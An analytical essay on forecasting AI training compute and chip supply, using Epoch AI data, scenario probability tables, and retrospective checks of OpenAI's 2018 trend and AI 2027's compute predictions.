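Epoch AI's chip sales data is the obvious source for the world's total, but the answer can depend on which chips it covers. It includes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so a startup's breakthrough chip would not show up unless Epoch added the company. It also counts chips when they are delivered, not when they start running, and doesn't subtract the ones that owners retire. For most of its 90% intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

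The unit also matters, because H100-equivalents measure only the speed of 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. A forecaster who wants to know how many AI agents could work at once should ask about that measure.

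Questions about the largest training run are the hardest to resolve. For Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), 13 staff members each gave a median and a 10th-to-90th percentile range for the cost of the hardware used for the largest training run in 2028, and for the number of notable models in 2027 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Both quantities are precisely defined, but companies rarely publish the numbers needed to check them. Questions like these should ask about the largest *publicly known* run, and forecasters should allow for the chance that a developer completes an enormous run without disclosing it.

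The answers are worth writing down and scoring afterwards. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts from an AI Digest survey about AI.

### Three surprises at once

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how far above the trend the largest training run could be if it starts at the end of 2027. Three surprises happen during that year:

- Buyers spend twice as much on AI chips as expected. At a supply elasticity of 0.5 to 3, they get 1.26 to 1.68 times as many chips.
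- A new design with ten times the compute per wafer gets 5% of the wafers, which raises the output of computing power 1.45 times.
- The developer raises the share of its compute that goes to one run from 20% to 50%, or 2.5 times.

Multiplying the three factors gives 1.26 × 1.45 × 2.5 = 4.6 at the low end and 1.68 × 1.45 × 2.5 = 6.1 at the high end. Training compute grows 4.5 times a year, so the run would be 1.0 to 1.2 years ahead of the trend.

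This is a little too high for the first year. Extra spending and a better design affect only new chips, but a training run can use old ones too. On the current trend, 2027 sales will make up about 61% of all the computing power sold by the end of that year. If those sales are 1.8 to 2.4 times as large as expected, the total is only 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. With the higher share, the run would be 3.8 to 4.7 times the size the trend predicts, or 0.9 to 1.0 years ahead. (This assumes that the developer's part of the world's compute is the same as it would have been without the surprises.)

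### Adding probabilities

The next step is to decide how likely each surprise is. The following probabilities are illustrative, but they have some basis in the evidence:

- **Doubled spending: 5%.** Even the fastest recent quarter of capex was only 1.28 times the trend.
- **New design: 2%.** Nvidia's V100 was the largest step in its data-center chips since 2016, and it caused no visible jump in training compute.
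- **Higher share: 20%.** A developer could do this by simply deciding to, and several developers are large enough to try. But it would have to take chips away from customers or from other research.

The three surprises are not independent, because the same event could cause more than one of them. A national emergency might bring in government money and also persuade developers to put other work aside. A breakthrough in chips could attract capital, as the discovery of fission did. The probability of all three happening together is probably higher than the 1 in 5,000 (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.2) it would be if they were independent.

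A simple way to include this is to assume two kinds of year. Each year has a 10% chance of being a "race" year, in which the probabilities are 41% for doubled spending, 11% for the new design and 65% for the higher share. In an ordinary year they are 1%, 1% and 15%. Each surprise is as likely overall as before, but the surprises are now more likely to happen in the same year.

| What happens in 2027 | Largest run relative to trend | Years ahead | Probability if independent | Probability with race years |
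|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surprise | 1× | 0 | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| More spending, a new design or both | 1.2–1.9× | 0.1–0.4 | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Higher share only | 2.5× | 0.6 | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| Higher share and one other surprise | 2.9–3.5× | 0.7–0.8 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| All three | 3.8–4.7× | 0.9–1.0 | 0.02% | 0.3% |

The race years make the combination of all three about 15 times as likely, but still very unlikely. They don't change the chance of a run at least twice as large as the trend predicts, which is 20% in both columns because no combination reaches that size without a higher share.

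Some links between the surprises work in the other direction. If spending doubled because customers wanted more AI services, a developer would lose more revenue by taking chips away from serving those customers. The extra spending would also raise the price of the memory and packaging that a new design might need.

### The weakest inputs

The starting share of 20% is close to a guess. AI 2027 estimated that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024 and only 4% for research experiments. Epoch AI later found that experiments used more of OpenAI's compute that year than final training runs did, so the share for the largest single run was probably well below 40%. A rise to 50% puts a developer 1.1 years ahead of the trend if it starts at 10%, but less than two months ahead if it starts at 40%.

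The trend is also uncertain. If growth is 6 times a year, the top of Epoch's 90% interval, the largest run at the end of 2027 would be twice as large as it would be with growth of 4.5 times a year, even without a surprise. A 5% chance of growth that fast would raise the probability of a run at least double the central prediction from 20% to about 24%.

Supply elasticity has surprisingly little effect here. Raising it from 0.5 to 3 increases the result for all three surprises from 3.8 to 4.7 times the trend, a difference of less than two months of trend growth. The best use of a day spent improving this forecast would be finding out how developers divide their compute.

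### OpenAI's 2018 trend

The best-known forecast of training compute started from a past trend. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018 and usually called "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. OpenAI did not claim the trend would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, companies already had far more chips for inference, and startups were developing specialized chips.

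Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied within two months that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, worked out when the trend would have to break. They did this for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, and found three limits:

- **Cost.** At Google's cloud prices, the largest run on the trend would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027.
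- **Chips.** By December 2025, one model would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. If the supply were ten times larger than they estimated, this would happen a year later.
- **Coordination.** The largest models no longer fit on one processor, and at some point the processors spend too much time waiting for each other's results.

They were right that the trend would break, and it may already have broken when they wrote. Extending the trend to the day GPT-3 came out gives a training run of about 20,000 petaFLOPS-days (each 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP), but GPT-3 took only 3,640. Extending it to July 2025 gives about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 900 times what xAI used for Grok 4.

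Their predictions of what would come next were less accurate. They expected progress to rely far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, but Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. At the prices they used, that much compute would have cost about $2.6 billion. Growth can therefore slow far below its old rate and still be extremely fast.

OpenAI's mistake probably came partly from where its data ended. AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model in the data for Epoch's study of three eras of machine learning, and AlphaGo Zero then held the record for almost four years. Both came out in 2017, at the end of the period OpenAI analyzed, so they made its trend line steeper. The study's preferred explanation is that OpenAI mixed two groups of models. Without the unusually large ones, the doubling time barely changed, from 4.5 months before the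 end of 2017 to 4.2 months afterwards.

Lohn and Musser's method works best on very steep trends. If their cost estimates were wrong by a factor of two, the breaking point would move by 3.4 months. Hyperscalers' capex, growing 1.7 times a year from $777 billion in 2026, would match today's US GDP in around 2033, so the trend must break before then. But a factor-of-two error would move that date by 1.3 years, and the limit is too far away to help much with a forecast for 2027 or 2028.

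### AI 2027 against the data

AI 2027's compute forecast, from April 2025, made specific predictions that we can already check. The later figures below are estimates, and those for 2026 assume current trends and plans continue to the end of the year.

| Quantity | AI 2027's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
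| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 53 million sold, 33–42 million running |
| Leading company's average compute in 2025 | 1 million | about 1 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest publicly known) |

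The forecasts for chips and money were very accurate, and if anything slightly low. Another table in the forecast gives lower costs, $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026. Using those figures would make the errors larger.

The exception is the training run forecast, which was eight times the largest known run, although a developer may have done a larger one in secret. AI 2027 assumed that the leading company would keep putting 40% of its compute into training, so the error may again come from the assumed share.

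An accurate compute forecast also did not produce an accurate forecast of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, puts progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects growth in training compute and human labor to slow, which moves its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

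### Counting models above a threshold

Epoch AI has also projected how many models will pass a given amount of training compute. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by the start of 2030.

The method first projects the largest training run from investment, price-performance and duration. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest roughly as they were in the past. Epoch also added up the power that all the projected runs would need in 2030. The total was unreasonably high in two of the three scenarios, so Epoch lowered its investment assumptions. This is a good check for any compute forecast, because each run may look plausible even when their total does not.

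Anyone grading the projection has to count models the way Epoch does. Epoch includes only notable models with an estimate of their training compute, and in 2023, 44 of 70 notable models had one. If developers disclose less, the count could fall short of the projection even if they train as many large models as Epoch expected. Epoch also counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because the company made R1 by training V3 further. It is best to wait until mid-2027 to count, since some models enter the data late.

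The count can show how widely a jump has spread. If one company trains a gigantic model, the record jumps but the count rises by only one, whereas the count should also rise quickly if chips suddenly become much cheaper for everyone.

### What to watch

The table lists indicators of a rise above the trend, starting with those that give the longest warning. The last column shows what we judge would be surprising enough to change a forecast.

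| Indicator | Warning | Expected | Surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's capex | 3–5 years for new factories | $75–90 billion in 2027 | Over $120 billion |
| Packaging and high-bandwidth memory capacity | 1–3 years | Growth of about 1.65× a year | Both more than double in a year |
| Nvidia's supply commitments for fiscal 2029 | 1–2 years | $92 billion so far | $400 billion by the end of 2027, without higher memory prices |
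| Largest data center | 1–2 years | About 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 | Over 10 million |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 3–6 months | 2.5× a year | Over 4× for two quarters in a row |
| Share of compute given to one run | None | Unknown | A developer cuts off customers to free chips for training |

The figure of 1.65 for packaging and memory is AI 2027's forecast, which assumes that raw capacity doubles each year but newer chips are harder to make. In the short run, packaging and memory deserve more attention than wafer production because they were the bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

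Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Growth at that rate from the 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 gives 1.4 million by late November 2026. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million, so the record is almost exactly on trend. If SpaceXAI used the whole site for 100 days, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization, it could complete a training run of about 10^28 FLOP, which the trend predicts for mid-2027.

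Forecasters can easily overreact to one company's news, because even a large jump in its shipments may add little to the world total. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But expected worldwide purchases for that quarter were about 9 million, and part of Broadcom's increase was normal growth. The unexpected part added roughly 8% to the quarter's worldwide total, or about one month of growth.

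A surprising reading should change the forecast in proportion to how much more likely that reading is under one explanation than another. Suppose a forecaster thinks spending has a 5% chance of doubling, or odds of 1 to 19. Nvidia's commitments then pass $400 billion, which she thinks is four times as likely if spending is about to double as if it isn't. The odds become 4 to 19, or a 17% chance. If she then reads that Micron has sold out and memory prices are rising, she should not multiply the odds by four again for each report, because all three developments could reflect the same memory shortage.

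### Signs of a sudden fall

A forecast should also allow for compute falling below its trend. A fall usually comes with less warning than a rise, because lenders can stop lending much faster than anyone can build a factory.

| Indicator | Warning | Surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Capex compared with operating cash | 3–12 months | The gap keeps widening while bond or share sales fail |
| Hyperscalers' spending plans | 3–12 months | Two or more cut next year's plans by over 20% |
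| Borrowing costs of AI developers and small cloud companies | A few months | Lenders refuse to refinance a large project |
| GPU rental prices | Weeks to months | A fall of over 30% while chip sales are on or below trend |
| Chips sold but not running | A few months | The gap grows to more than six months of sales |
| Conflict over Taiwan | Possibly none | Any interruption to shipping |

The first of these has already given one correct warning. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 projection that the capex of the five largest hyperscalers would exceed their operating cash in the third quarter, and it now has. This alone does not mean that spending is about to fall.

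Cuts by these companies would also matter more than they used to. According to Epoch AI, the five held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Rental prices are useful because they respond quickly to demand. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year. In June, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. While this lasts, a company that cancels a lease should be able to find someone else to take it. A fall in prices is harder to interpret, since it could mean demand has collapsed or many new chips have arrived. Chip sales can help tell these apart, because a glut of new chips should show up there first.

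An interruption in Taiwan would cause the most abrupt slowdown. If all deliveries of AI chips stopped at the start of 2027, the total sold would still be about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, a full year behind the trend, which would have reached 137 million. Developers could partly make up for this by giving their largest runs a bigger share of their existing chips, so the record for training compute might keep rising for a while after deliveries stopped.
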